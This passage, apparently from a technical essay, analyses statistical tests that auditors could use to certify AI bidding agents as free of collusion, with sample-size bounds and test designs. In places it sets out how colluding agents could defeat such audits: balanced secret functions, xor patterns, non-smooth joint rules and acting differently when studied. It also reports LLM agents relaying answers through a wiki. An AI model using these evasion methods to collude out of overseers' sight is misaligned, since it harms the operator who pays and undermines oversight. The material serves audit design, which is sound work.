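The loss of power also appears in simulations. When Kim and colleagues applied a local permutation test to two variables that were perfectly correlated in every context, the test's power kept falling as they increased the number of contexts.

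### Certifying instead of accusing

The results so far limit how often an auditor can accuse colluding agents without also accusing honest ones. But the grid operator asked for a certificate, so the auditor has to keep the false-certificate rate low. The same kind of averaging limits how often the auditor can certify honest agents while keeping that rate low, even when the agents are as simple as two separate coins.

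Suppose there are N equally likely contexts, and compare two kinds of agents:

- Honest agents each toss their own fair coin every day, with 1 for a high bid and 0 for a low one.
- Linked agents share a secret function h, which assigns 0 or 1 to every context. Agent A tosses a fair coin and B learns the result through a hidden link. If h(Z) = 0, B makes the same bid as A, and if h(Z) = 1, it makes the opposite bid. In symbols, Y = X xor h(Z), where "xor" gives 0 when its two inputs are equal and 1 when they differ.

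Whatever h is, A's bid determines B's in every context, so the linked agents are at the maximum distance from independence, 0.5. A procedure with a false-certificate rate of beta for some epsilon below 0.5 therefore certifies them with probability at most beta for every h.

The agents could choose h at random by tossing a fair coin for each context before the first auction. The procedure would still certify them with probability at most beta, because that bound holds for every h.

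If no context repeats in a record of n days, the n values of h that the agents used are independent fair coin tosses that the auditor has never seen. Each day, B's bid is A's bid combined with one of these tosses. Whether A bids 0 or 1, B's bid is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is independent of A's bid and of everything that happened on other days. The record therefore consists of 2n independent fair coin tosses, exactly as it does for honest agents.

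On records without repeats, then, the procedure certifies honest agents exactly as often as it certifies linked agents with a random h. The contexts themselves have the same distribution in both cases, so repeats are equally likely too. Even if the procedure certified honest agents every time a context repeated, it could not do better than

P(honest agents receive a certificate) ≤ beta + n(n − 1)/2N.

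With 100 days and a million contexts, the last term is about 0.005. An auditor who wants a false-certificate rate of 5 percent can therefore certify these honest agents at most 5.5 percent of the time. If the context is continuous, the last term disappears and the limit falls to 5 percent, the same rate allowed for the linked agents.

The table gives the last term for several cases. Where it is above 1, the argument sets no limit.

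| Number of contexts | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.04 | above 1 | above 1 |
| One million | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| One billion | below 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |

This is a routine application of a standard method for proving lower bounds. One fixes a distribution, draws another at random, and shows that no test can tell the fixed one from the average over the random draws. Neykov and colleagues, who credit the method to Yuri Ingster, use it to work out how small a dependence a test can detect under smoothness assumptions.

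The closest published argument to this one may be another exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, who ask whether one can ever confidently conclude that two variables are independent. They reduce this to the seemingly easier task of ruling out that Y is an exact function of X. Even that is impossible if X is continuous, because no value of X ever repeats, so some function always fits the data perfectly. As a result, a test that wrongly rules out a function at most 5 percent of the time will rule one out at most 5 percent of the time for every pair of variables, including independent ones.

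### How far the argument reaches

The linked agents in this example would not make much money. For nearly every h, they both bid high on about a quarter of days, as often as two honest agents tossing coins. The operator pays the same in either case, so may wonder why the link matters.

Agents could instead share a secret list of coin flips and always make the same bid. They both bid high half the time, so the operator pays the high price twice as often as it would with two honest coin-tossers. Their matching bids distinguish them from the coin-tossers, but they resemble another honest pair, two unconnected copies of a model that follow the same fixed rule, X = Y = g(Z). If g is chosen by flipping a fair coin for each context, records in which no context repeats again have exactly the same distribution for both pairs. An auditor who rarely certifies the colluding agents must therefore also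 rarely certify the honest copies, on average over g.

The argument depends on the false-certificate rate being a worst case over every possible h, including functions with no pattern. An auditor who assumed that h is the same in every context could expose linked agents by counting matches over 100 days, because they would either always match or always differ. Milder assumptions can also help, for example that agents behave similarly when gas prices are similar.

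The argument also does not apply when contexts repeat. If a context occurs twice, the linked agents' bids must either match on both days or differ on both days, which happens only half the time with honest coin-tossers. The argument is therefore consistent with the earlier example, in which an auditor with 100 days certified honest agents 94 percent of the time, because all of those days had the same context.

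Suppose ten contexts occur twice each, and the auditor certifies a pair if it breaks this pattern at least once. The auditor will never certify linked agents of this kind, and will certify the honest coin-tossers 1,023 times out of 1,024. A weaker link would sometimes break the pattern too, so ruling it out would take more repeats. With a million equally likely contexts, the auditor would have to wait for about 4,500 daily auctions, or twelve years, to expect ten repeats, unless the auditor could create them by rerunning the agents on old inputs.

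## How many observations a certificate needs

If the auditor describes each day by a limited number of facts, such as whether gas is expensive and whether it is a weekday, contexts repeat. The auditor can then certify agents without assuming anything about how they respond to the context, though doing so may require a very long record.

### Adding up many small tables

The test that Canonne and colleagues designed for this setting combines weak evidence from many contexts. For two agents that each bid high or low, the auditor proceeds as follows:

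1. Sort the days into groups with the same context, and set aside any group with fewer than four days.
2. In each remaining group, estimate the square of D, where D = P(both high) × P(both low) − P(only A high) × P(only B high).
3. Multiply each estimate by the number of days in its group, because larger groups give more accurate estimates.
4. Add the results, and accept the pair as conditionally independent if the total is below a threshold proportional to the square root of N or n, whichever is smaller.

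D is the covariance of the two bids, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. The distance between a pair's table and the independent table with the same totals is always twice the absolute value of D. For the coordinating pair on cold weekdays, D is 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.10, so the distance is 0.2. Neykov and colleagues use the same statistic for continuous prices after sorting the prices into bins. This works only if agents respond similarly to similar prices.

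The auditor squares D because it can be positive in some contexts and negative in others, so the unsquared values would roughly cancel for the linked agents who shared a secret function h. But squaring a covariance measured on a few days would make honest agents look dependent, because chance errors no longer cancel once squared. The auditor therefore needs an estimate of D² that is correct on average.

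Two days are enough to estimate D itself. The auditor scores the pair of days +1/2 if both bids changed in the same direction, −1/2 if they changed in opposite directions, and 0 if either bid stayed the same. The average score is D. With four days, the auditor can multiply the score from one pair of days by the score from the other, and because the pairs are independent, the product averages D × D. Four days can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the estimate of D × D is the average of the three products. For example, if both agents bid high on the same two days and low on the other two, the products are 1/4, 1/4 and 0, so the estimate is 1/6. Some groups of four days give zero or a negative number, and for honest agents the estimates average exactly zero.

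### Why three days per context are not enough

Canonne and colleagues prove that no estimate of this square from fewer than four observations can be correct on average. They also show that other methods have the same limit, by constructing honest agents and dependent agents that look identical in any three observations. The table gives an example of their construction. Each context has one of the listed types, chosen at random and unknown to the auditor.

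| Pair | Share of contexts | Both high | Only A high | Only B high | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/2 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Honest | 1/2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Dependent | 3/4 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Dependent | 1/8 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Dependent | 1/8 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

For both pairs, the probability that both agents bid high averages 0.26 across contexts, its square averages 0.0776, and its cube averages 0.025376. Any pattern of bids over three days in one context is therefore equally likely for either pair, so an auditor who never sees a context more than three times cannot tell the pairs apart, however many contexts there are. A small difference appears on the fourth day. Both agents bid high four times in a row in 0.87 percent of contexts for the honest pair and 0.90 percent for the dependent pair.

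In the earlier example, two visits to each context exposed the linked agents, but the auditor was comparing them with one particular honest pair, who tossed fair coins. A general test also has to accept honest agents whose habits vary between contexts in ways the auditor doesn't know.

### Acceptance as a certificate

Given enough days, the test of Canonne and colleagues accepts conditionally independent agents and rejects agents farther than epsilon from conditional independence, each with probability at least 2/3. The rejection guarantee covers every pair beyond epsilon, so the auditor can treat acceptance as a certificate with a false-certificate rate of at most 1/3.

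An error rate of one in three is too high for a certificate, but the auditor can reduce it by splitting a longer record into batches, testing each one and taking a majority vote. With 23 batches, both error rates fall below 5 percent.

The certificate bounds the average distance from independence across contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. Agents that bid independently on four days out of five and match perfectly on the fifth are therefore still within 0.1 of independence. Canonne and colleagues measure distance to the nearest conditionally independent distribution. The distance to the independent table with the same totals can be up to four times as large.

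The test's guarantee does not cover agents whose dependence lies between zero and epsilon. This matters if honest agents are slightly dependent, perhaps because the auditor left a minor input out of the context. Reliably accepting such agents may require much more data. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) proves this for the simpler task of checking whether a variable takes each of its possible values equally often. With a million values, allowing departures of up to 0.05 while still catching those of 0.1 raises the number of observations needed from on the order of 100,000 to more than a million. The result does not cover conditional independence, but it is a reason to expect a similar increase there.

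### The number of days

For yes/no actions, Canonne and colleagues prove that the sample complexity is, up to a constant factor,

max( N^(1/2)/ε², min( N^(7/8)/ε, N^(6/7)/ε^(8/7) ) ).

These powers come from comparing signal with noise. For honest agents, each group contributes a random error of roughly constant size, so the total error is about the square root of the number of groups, which is at most √N and at most √n. If agents coordinate a little in every common context, the signal is about nε², which reaches √N when n is about √N/ε².

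Agents are often harder to catch if they act independently on most days and coordinate fully in rare contexts, each with a probability of about ε/N. Such a context occurs nε/N times on average, and its chance of occurring four times is roughly the fourth power of that. Over N contexts, the signal is therefore about

N × (nε/N)⁴ = n⁴ε⁴/N³.

Setting this equal to √N gives n = N^(7/8)/ε. When there are fewer days than contexts, the noise is √n instead, which gives N^(6/7)/ε^(8/7).

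| Yes/no facts in the context | Contexts | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 140 | 570 | 57,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,200 | 4,300 | 320,000 |
| about 20 | one million | 870,000 | 1.8 million | 18 million |
| 40 | about 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 3.4 × 10¹² |

These figures give only a rough scale, because the formula leaves out a constant factor. They also assume error rates of 1/3, before any majority vote to reduce them. Even so, 4,300 daily auctions would take about 12 years. A record of 1.8 million auctions would take almost 5,000 years at one a day, or 17 years at one every five minutes. For forty yes/no facts, agents making a thousand decisions a second would need about nine years.

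The number of days the auditor needs grows more slowly than the number of contexts. At ε = 0.1, the auditor needs about four days per context with 1,024 contexts, and about a quarter of a day per context with 10¹². Even in the second case, some contexts will occur four times by chance, and the test relies on those.

Two obstacles remain in practice. The proof assumes a random number of observations, and the threshold contains an unspecified constant. *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2023) removes the assumption and takes its threshold from a local permutation test, which keeps its level for any number of days. An auditor can therefore tell the firms exactly how often honest agents would be accused. The auditor can't give the operator an equally exact false-certificate rate, because the number of days needed to reach a stated rate still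 depends on an unspecified constant.

Kim and colleagues also prove that the standard chi-squared test can lose all its power when contexts greatly outnumber observations. For yes/no actions, each context's two-by-two table adds at most its number of observations to the chi-squared statistic, so the statistic cannot exceed n, the total number of observations. The usual threshold for an accusation is slightly above N, the number of contexts. With 100,000 daily observations and a million contexts, the statistic is at most 100,000 and the threshold is about 1,002,000, so the test can never lead to an accusation.

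### More varied actions and mutual information

Real bids have more than two levels, so the test needs more observations. If each agent has as many possible actions as there are contexts, Canonne and colleagues show that the requirement at a fixed epsilon grows as N^(7/4). With a thousand contexts and a thousand prices, this is about 180,000 observations, again ignoring constants. Their general formula, which also covers cases in between, gives a scale of 320,000 days for 1,024 contexts, 100 price levels and ε = 0.1, compared with 4,300 days when bids are only high or low. The auditor could reduce this by rounding prices to "high" and "low", but then the certificate would not rule out coordination within each category.

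The auditor can also choose a different measure of dependence. Conditional mutual information is the average, over contexts and actions, of

log [ P(X, Y | Z) / (P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z)) ].

With natural logarithms, the mutual information between the agents' actions is 0 for independent agents, 0.086 for the coordinating pair on cold weekdays, and 0.69 for agents that always make the same fair-coin bid. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, test it by creating artificial days, each of which combines A's action from one day with B's action from another day with the same context. The artificial days show how the agents would behave if they acted independently, and the test checks whether the real days differ from them.

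For yes/no actions, Seyfried and colleagues find that the requirement is, up to logarithmic factors,

max( N^(3/4)/ε, min( N^(7/8)/ε, N^(6/7)/ε^(8/7) ) ),

where epsilon is now an amount of mutual information. They prove that this is the best possible for yes/no actions, but only conjecture it for larger action sets in general. Although the 1/ε² term is gone, certificates do not necessarily become cheaper. If fair-coin bidders are at a distance of 0.1 from independence in every context, their mutual information is only about 0.02. With a million contexts, excluding 0.02 takes about 9 million observations, compared with 1.8 million for a distance of 0.1.

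The extra data gives the operator a stronger certificate. Agents could match perfectly on a fifth of days and stay within a distance of 0.1, but matching perfectly on more than about 3 percent of days would push their mutual information above 0.02. Collecting the extra data may be worthwhile for an operator who worries about occasional, complete collusion.

### Groups of agents

Among 20 agents there are 190 pairs, but 1,048,555 groups of two or more. Certifying every pair does not certify the larger groups.

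Suppose agents 1 and 2 each decide whether to bid high by tossing a fair coin, and agent 3 bids high exactly when their bids differ, so X3 = X1 xor X2. Agent 3 bids high half the time whatever agent 1 bids, and the same holds for agent 2. Every pair is therefore independent, and no amount of data on pairs would reveal the dependence. But any two bids determine the third, so only four of the eight possible combinations occur, and the three agents together are at a distance of 0.5 from independence. Similarly, if one of 20 agents bids the xor of the other 19 agents' coin tosses, every group of 19 is independent, but all 20 together are dependent.

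Many ordinary cartels would be easier to find. If three firms randomly choose which of them will submit the only low bid in each round, each pair of bids has a covariance of −1/9, which a test of pairs can detect. Xor patterns are a greater concern when the agents may be trying to evade such a test.

In one experiment, pairs of agents were enough to describe the coordination. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback. When Riedl told the agents to think about what the others might do, the guesses of three agents predicted the whole group's later error better than chance, but the best pair among the three predicted it about as well. Riedl reduced each guess to two categories because finer categories make unrelated agents look connected when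 records are short. He also acknowledges that measures limited to pairs miss dependence in larger groups.

The auditor can test all 20 agents at once instead of testing a million groups separately. *Optimal Prediction-Augmented Algorithms for Testing Independence of Distributions* (Aliakbarpour, Azizi and Stevens, 2026) gives a tight bound on the number of observations this takes in a single context. For 20 yes/no agents, the largest term in the bound is √(2²⁰)/ε², or about 100,000 observations at ε = 0.1, and each further agent multiplies it by about 1.4. The paper's method can also use a forecast of the agents' behaviour, such as last year's record, without assuming the forecast is accurate. A forecast can reduce the number of observations needed when a few agents have many possible actions, but not for 20 yes/no agents, because it does not reduce the largest term.

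Checking only groups of up to k agents takes fewer observations. *On closeness to k-wise uniformity* (O'Donnell and Zhao, 2018) studies the case where honest agents toss independent fair coins. For d agents, the number of observations grows as d^(k/2)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 agents and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,000 for pairs, 9,000 for groups of three and 40,000 for groups of four. The paper also shows that small departures in separate groups can add up. If every pair is within 0.01 of two fair coins, the whole set may still be about 0.2 from the nearest distribution in which all pairs are exactly fair and independent.

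### Testing many pairs

An auditor who tests each of 190 honest pairs at a level of 5 percent will make 9.5 false accusations on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. Testing each pair at 0.05/190, or about 0.026 percent, keeps the chance of any false accusation at or below 5 percent, even if the tests are related.

This correction is fairly easy to meet when data are plentiful because, as Aliakbarpour and colleagues note, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of one over the error rate. By that rule, correcting for 190 pairs takes about three times as much data per test, and correcting for all 1,048,555 groups takes about six times as much. Short records are a bigger problem. In the permutation test without a context, eight perfectly matching days gave a probability of 1.4 percent, far too high to meet the corrected limit.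 Even agents that always match and bid high half the time would need 16 days to meet it.

Certificates need a different correction. Suppose the auditor certifies the whole set only if all 190 pairs pass. If one pair is beyond epsilon, the set can receive a certificate only if that pair passes, so the false-certificate rate is no higher than for a single pair. But honest agents now have 190 chances to fail. If each honest pair passed 95 percent of the time and the results were independent, the whole set would pass less than once in 10,000 audits. The auditor therefore has to make failures by honest pairs much rarer, which again takes more data. An auditor who instead certifies each passing pair separately must also correct the false-certificate rate, because each additional bad pair is another chance to issue a false certificate.

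### Agents that remember and learn

The day counts so far assume that days do not influence one another. *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory* (2017) notes that most research on testing distributions makes this assumption. Bidding agents will often violate it because they remember past auctions and adjust to them.

Suppose two honest agents each repeat their own previous bid nine days in ten and otherwise switch. Each still bids high half the time, and neither reacts to the other. But once their bids match, they tend to keep matching, so 100 days carry about as much information as 22 independent ones. The earlier 100-day test would wrongly flag this pair about 37 percent of the time instead of 5.7 percent. If the coordinating pair's matches lasted equally long, its chance of falsely receiving a certificate would also rise, from about 1 percent to roughly 14 percent.

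Adding yesterday's two bids to the context removes this problem for agents with one day of memory, but quadruples the number of contexts. With ten other yes/no facts and ε = 0.1, the scale rises from 4,300 to about 14,500 days. Each further day of memory more than triples the scale.

Another remedy is to leave gaps between the days used. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) describes procedures that skip strongly correlated observations until a test indicates that the remaining ones can be treated as independent. Keeping every tenth day would nearly remove the correlation in the example, but collecting 100 usable days would then take 1,000. This remedy also relies on another negative test result, this time for correlation, and an agent may have a longer memory than that test can detect.

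Measuring the length of an agent's memory itself requires a long record of observations. The mixing time of a process is roughly how long it takes to forget its starting state. Judd and Esposito (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, prove lower bounds on the record needed to estimate an average version of it. The required length grows in proportion to the mixing time, and it quadruples when the tolerance of the estimate is halved. The constants in the bounds are very small, so the bounds show how the required length grows but do not give a minimum number of days. They also assume that the process follows the same rules throughout, which is not true of an agent that is still learning.

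*The Dynamic Generalized Covariance Measure for Conditional Independence Testing* (Wieck-Sosa, Haddad and Ramdas, 2025) gives a test that allows behaviour to change over time. The test predicts each agent's action from the context, using a prediction rule that can also change, and checks whether the two agents' prediction errors are correlated. It controls the rate of false accusations in long records if the predictions become accurate quickly enough and the influence of the past fades. It misses dependence that is positive in some contexts and negative in others if the two cancel on average, as they do when linked agents use a balanced secret function.

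An agent's habit of making several edits in a row can hide coordination between agents from a statistical test. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board, where they passed one another answers to research tasks. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed the public log and found relay messages in 4,320 revisions (31.6 percent). Murtuza also tested whether pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours came from different agents more often than chance would predict. The initial analysis found a highly significant excess, but only because it had discarded every pair by the same agent. In the corrected analysis, different agents had made 24,052 of 27,162 pairs, significantly fewer than when Murtuza shuffled the agents' names. Consecutive edits by single agents had outweighed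 the coordination, so an auditor looking for an excess of pairs by different agents would have found none.

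## Assumptions that make testing possible

In an auction with an exact gas price, contexts never repeat, so the auditor has to assume something about the agents. The assumption must rule out the strange honest pairs behind the impossibility theorem to keep false accusations rare. It must also rule out linked agents whose dependence the test would miss, to keep false certificates rare. Experience with ordinary agents may support an assumption about honest pairs. An assumption about linked agents is harder to defend, because those agents may have chosen their behaviour in order to pass.

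### Similar contexts, similar behaviour

Perhaps the most natural assumption is that an agent behaves almost the same when gas costs 73.12 as when it costs 73.13. Let the gas price run from 0 to 1. For any two prices z and z', Neykov and colleagues require that

Σ |P(X = x | Z = z) − P(X = x | Z = z')| ≤ L × |z − z'|,

where the sum runs over A's possible bids, and they require the same of B. The constant L limits how fast behaviour can change. With high and low bids and L = 1, moving the gas price by a tenth of its range changes the probability of a high bid by at most 0.05.

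The auditor can then sort the gas prices into m equal bins, treat each bin as one context, and apply the four-day test described earlier. Wide bins mix days on which the agents behave differently, which creates an error of about 1/m. Narrow bins contain few days each, and the smallest distance the auditor can detect is then about m^(1/4)/n^(1/2). These two quantities are equal, at about n^(-2/5), when m is about n^(2/5). Neykov and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no test can detect smaller distances.

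When bids are continuous, the detectable distance is n^(-2s/(5s+2)), where s describes how smooth the joint density of the two bids is. If s is 1, the density changes at a limited rate, and if s is 2, its slope does too. Setting each distance equal to epsilon gives the following numbers of days.

| Bids | Numbers in the context | Detectable distance | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low | 1 | n^(-2/5) | 320 | 100,000 |
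| Continuous, s = 1 | 1 | n^(-2/7) | 3,200 | 10 million |
| Continuous, s = 2 | 1 | n^(-1/3) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Continuous, s = 1 | 2 | n^(-1/4) | 10,000 | 100 million |

These scales are rough because they omit constants that depend on L, and because Neykov and colleagues measure distance on a scale twice as large as total variation. Still, 320 daily auctions take less than a year, which is a short time for testing in a context that never repeats.

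The main rates hold when the context is a single number, and the extension to continuous bids covers contexts of at most two numbers. Nobody has proved that the extension's formula holds for ten. If it did, the detectable distance would be n^(-1/8) when s is 1, and detecting a distance of ε = 0.1 would take on the order of 100 million days.

Honest agents can easily violate the smoothness assumption. Suppose two unconnected agents both bid high whenever the gas price is above 0.505. With 100,000 days and 100 bins, about 1,000 days fall in the bin from 0.50 to 0.51. The bids match on all of them and are high on about half, so the covariance in that bin is 0.25, and the bin adds 1,000 × 0.25² = 62.5 to the total. Even if the agents tossed fair coins in the other 99 bins, chance errors there would typically change the total by only about 0.9. A test that allowed only for chance errors would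 wrongly flag this pair.

Language models that choose at random can be smoother than this. Such a model gives each option a score and picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Neykov and colleagues show that distributions of this form satisfy their condition if the scores change gradually with the context. A direct calculation shows that if no score changes faster than L, the constant in the condition is at most L. But operators can divide the scores by a setting called the temperature, and a temperature of 0.1 multiplies this bound by ten. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the option with the highest score, so its behaviour jumps wherever the two highest scores cross.

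Recent evidence casts doubt on the assumption that the scores change gradually. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes how models react to small changes in the wording, template or spelling of a prompt, the text a model receives, even when its meaning stays the same. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) points to one likely reason. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and two nearly identical strings can split into different tokens. *Brittlebench* (2026) found this sensitivity in every model it tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much performance as models with downloadable weights when words were changed or context was added, although paraphrasing did comparatively little harm.

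In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 open-source models and found that prompt sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models with supervised fine-tuning, and when the prompt included worked examples.

None of this work gives a value for L in an auction. Results about wording may overstate the problem there, because a bidding agent probably receives its data in a fixed template where only the digits change. But *Same Meaning, Different Scores* cites research on school mathematics problems in which changing the numbers had an especially strong effect. An auditor would do better to measure how each agent responds to small price changes than to assume a value for L.

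But even a perfect measurement of each agent would not protect the operator. Suppose agent A tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bid high or low, and B copies A's bid when the last digit of the gas price is even and makes the opposite bid when it is odd. Each agent bids high half the time at every gas price, so L is zero for both. Only their joint behaviour changes abruptly with the price. In any bin wide enough to contain many last digits, the bids match about half the time and look independent, so the auditor certifies the pair. Neykov and colleagues exclude such pairs by separately assuming that the joint behaviour of dependent agents is also smooth. That may be reasonable when the dependence comes from nature, but these agents can choose a rule that violates the assumption with no loss to themselves.

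### Predicting each agent's bid

Shah and Peters follow their impossibility theorem with the original version of the covariance test that Wieck-Sosa and colleagues adapted to changing behaviour. The auditor fits a model to predict each agent's bid from the context, using any regression method. If the predictions on day i are f(zᵢ) and g(zᵢ), the auditor multiplies the two prediction errors:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − f(zᵢ)) × (yᵢ − g(zᵢ)).

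The generalised covariance measure is the average of these products, normalised by their standard deviation:

T = √n × mean(R) / sd(R).

When the agents are conditionally independent and the predictions are good, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution when the record is long. An auditor who accuses a pair whenever T is above 1.96 or below −1.96 will then accuse about 5 percent of honest pairs.

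Whether the predictions are "good" depends on the mean squared difference between each agent's predicted bid and its true average bid in each context. Apart from some milder conditions, Shah and Peters require the product of this number for A and this number for B to shrink faster than 1/n. Very accurate predictions of one agent can therefore make up for mediocre predictions of the other.

For example, suppose two honest agents each bid high with probability 0.6 on cold days and 0.4 on warm days, and cold and warm days are equally common. The context includes the weather, but both prediction models leave it out and always predict 0.5. Both predictions are too low by 0.1 on cold days and too high by 0.1 on warm days, so the product of the two errors is always 0.01. Over 10,000 days, this raises T by about 4, and the auditor accuses the pair 98 percent of the time. If the errors were 0.02 instead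 of 0.1, the accusation rate would be about 5.3 percent.

The auditor may not notice the larger mistake. If a high bid is coded as 1 and a low bid as 0, always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 every day. Predicting the correct probability gives the same error when the agent tosses a fair coin. A good score on fresh data is therefore reassuring only if the auditor knows how random the agent is.

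Long contexts make both prediction and binning harder, but they hurt binning more. If the auditor knows nothing else about the agents, the condition roughly requires the average behaviour of at least one agent to have half as many derivatives as the context has numbers. A context of ten numbers would require about five derivatives. Other structure can replace this smoothness, such as an agent's average bid depending linearly on only a few of many facts.

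Using the covariance also avoids flagging some honest agents that other tests would flag. Suppose both agents bid more erratically on days when the gas market is volatile. Their prediction errors are large on the same days, so a test for any relation between the errors would find one. But the products of the errors still average zero.

The drawback, which the adapted version shares, is that positive and negative dependence can cancel. Let A's bid X be +1 or −1 with equal probability in every context, and let B bid Y = X × h(Z), where h is +1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half. Each agent's average bid is zero in every context, so the correct prediction is always zero and the auditor makes no mistakes. Since X² = 1,

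R = X × Y = X² × h(Z) = h(Z),

which averages zero. A's bid determines B's every day, but the auditor accuses this pair no more often than an honest one.

Such agents do not raise the share of high-price days. With bids coded as 1 and 0, the average conditional covariance equals the share of days on which both agents bid high, minus the share expected from independent agents with the same habits in each context. Shah and Peters also prove that if the auditor fits the predictions on separate data, the mean of R estimates this average with an error proportional to 1/√n. For agents that bid high half the time, the margin of error after 10,000 days is about half a percentage point. The auditor could then certify that dependence raises the share of high-price days by no more than a small stated amount. This is narrower than certifying independence but close to what the operator cares about.

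However, an average that counts every day equally can miss coordination when the operator buys more power on some days than on others. Suppose half of all days are busy and half are quiet, and the operator buys three times as much power on busy days. The agents always make the same bid on busy days and opposite bids on quiet days. They both bid high on a quarter of days, as honest coin-tossers would, and the average covariance is zero. But the operator pays the high price for 50 percent more power than it would with honest agents. An auditor could catch this pair by multiplying each R by the amount of power bought that day.

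More generally, the auditor can list weights in advance and use the largest resulting T, with a stricter limit to allow for the extra comparisons. Agents that know the list can choose h so that every weighted average is zero. Searching the data for revealing weights is also risky. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) studies kernel tests, which compare many transformations of the prediction errors at once. Adapting how such a test uses the context can be vital for its power but can also increase false accusations. According to the paper, the main difficulty is prediction error, which fitting and testing on separate data does not by itself remove.

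In simulations from *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026), every method controlled false accusations on a benchmark of hard cases in an "oracle" setting, where it did not have to rely on estimates. When the methods did have to rely on estimates, several made too many false accusations, lost statistical power, or both. The paper's own method did better, but an auditor always works with estimates of some kind.

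### Knowing how one agent behaves

The auditor may know one agent, A, much better than the other, B, perhaps from a long record of A's bids in other markets. If the auditor knows A's exact distribution of bids in each context, testing doesn't require repeated contexts or any assumptions about B's behaviour.

The conditional randomisation test, which Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, credit to Candès and colleagues, works as follows:

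1. Choose a statistic, such as the number of days on which the bids match.
2. For each day in the record, draw an artificial bid for A from its known distribution in that day's context, ignoring B.
3. Repeat this to make M artificial records, each with B's real bids.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of artificial records that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + M), and accuse if p is at most 0.05.

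If the agents are conditionally independent, A's real bids are one more draw from the same distribution, and the real record is equally likely to have any rank. So the rate of false accusations is at most 5 percent for any number of days. The auditor needs at least 19 artificial records to reach p = 0.05, and at least 3,799 to meet the corrected limit for 190 pairs.

Suppose the auditor knows that A chooses its bid each day by tossing a fair coin, and B's bids match A's on ten days with ten different contexts. The permutation test described earlier has nothing to shuffle in this record, because no context repeats. But only one artificial record in 1,024 would match B's bids on all ten days, so the auditor can accuse the pair. The impossibility theorem does not apply, because its proof relies on honest pairs in which A follows a different distribution from the one the auditor knows.

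Berrett and colleagues propose a variant, the conditional permutation test, that rearranges A's real bids instead of drawing new ones. It favours arrangements that are plausible given the contexts:

P(arrangement) ∝ q(first bid | z₁) × … × q(last bid | zₙ),

where q is A's known distribution. Suppose A bids high with probability 0.9 when gas is expensive and 0.1 when it is cheap, and the record shows a high bid on an expensive day and a low bid on a cheap one. Keeping the bids in place has weight 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and swapping them has weight 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The test therefore keeps them in place about 99 percent of the time.

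In practice the auditor will know A's distribution only approximately. Berrett and colleagues prove that for both tests,

P(false accusation) ≤ α + d,

where α is the intended level and d is the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of A's whole record. This distance grows with the number of days. If A really bids high 52 percent of the time and the auditor assumes 50 percent, d is 0.02 for one day, about 0.16 for 100 days and about 0.95 for 10,000.

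An unfortunate choice of statistic and level can make the randomisation test's error nearly as large as this bound. Simple statistics are probably safer. The permutation test avoids the error in this example because rearranging A's bids preserves how many of them are high. It requires knowing only how the odds of a high bid change between contexts, and in simulations by Berrett and colleagues it often produced far fewer false accusations than the randomisation test.

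The auditor can reduce d by studying A in a separate record that need not include B. If k numbers describe A's behaviour, d is on the order of √(nk/N'), where N' is the length of the separate record. For a test of 100 days, with k = 20 and a separate record of 200,000 decisions, d is about 0.1. The auditor might also obtain A's distribution by rerunning A on old inputs. Both methods require A to behave the same way when studied as it did in the auction. A linked agent has a reason to behave differently if it can tell the study from the auction.

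Even exact knowledge of A guarantees only the test's level (its false-positive rate), not its power to detect coordination. If no context repeats, linked agents using a randomly chosen secret function h produce records with the same distribution as those of honest coin-tossers, so no statistic can separate them. An auditor who guessed h could catch the pair almost at once by counting the days on which B followed it, but each statistic tests for a particular kind of dependence, and the agents can choose another.

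The test also has no power when A's bid is a fixed function of the context. Every artificial bid is then identical to the real one, so every artificial record ties with the real record and p is always 1.

### Shuffling among similar days

An auditor who does not know A's distribution can shuffle A's bids among days with similar contexts. But this can make honest agents look dependent, as any coarse record of the context can. The two agents that share a threshold at 0.505 are an example.

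Shuffling within bins nevertheless works well in simulations. In one by Neykov and colleagues, X and Y depended on the context and on a hidden random number they shared. With 1,000 observations, the test detected the dependence about 90 percent of the time, and its rate of false accusations was mostly about 6 percent. Neykov and colleagues could not prove that this rate would stay low in general.

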